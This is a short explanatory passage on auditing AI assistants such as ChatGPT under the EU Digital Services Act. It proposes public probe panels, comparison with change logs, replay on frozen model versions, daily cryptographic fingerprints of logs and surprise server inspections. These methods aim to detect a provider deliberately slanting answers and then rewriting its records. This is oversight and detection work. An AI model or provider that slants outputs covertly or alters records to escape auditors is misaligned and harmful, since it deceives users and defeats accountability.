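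On August 31, 2026, according to Uberti-Bona Marin and colleagues, the European Commission designated ChatGPT a Very Large Online Search Engine under the EU's Digital Services Act. This subjects ChatGPT to independent audits and lets researchers request data. Whether that helps identify the cause of a shift will depend on what auditors obtain. Aggregate usage figures would help identify shifts caused by changes in users' questions, but finding a deliberate slant requires old system prompts, frozen model versions, complete change logs and training rewards.

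An outside group could run a public probe panel and publish the dates on which answers shifted. An auditor with confidential access would then compare those dates with the provider's change log, replay the questions on frozen versions of the assistant, and report whether a recorded change accounts for each shift. The provider would not have to publish its prompts or weights.

The provider could still rewrite the log before the auditor arrived. To prevent this, it could publish a cryptographic fingerprint of the log every day, a short code that would no longer match if anyone edited an earlier entry. The fingerprint would not prove that the servers had used the logged prompt. To check that, the auditor would need to inspect the live servers without warning and compare their prompt with the one in the log.
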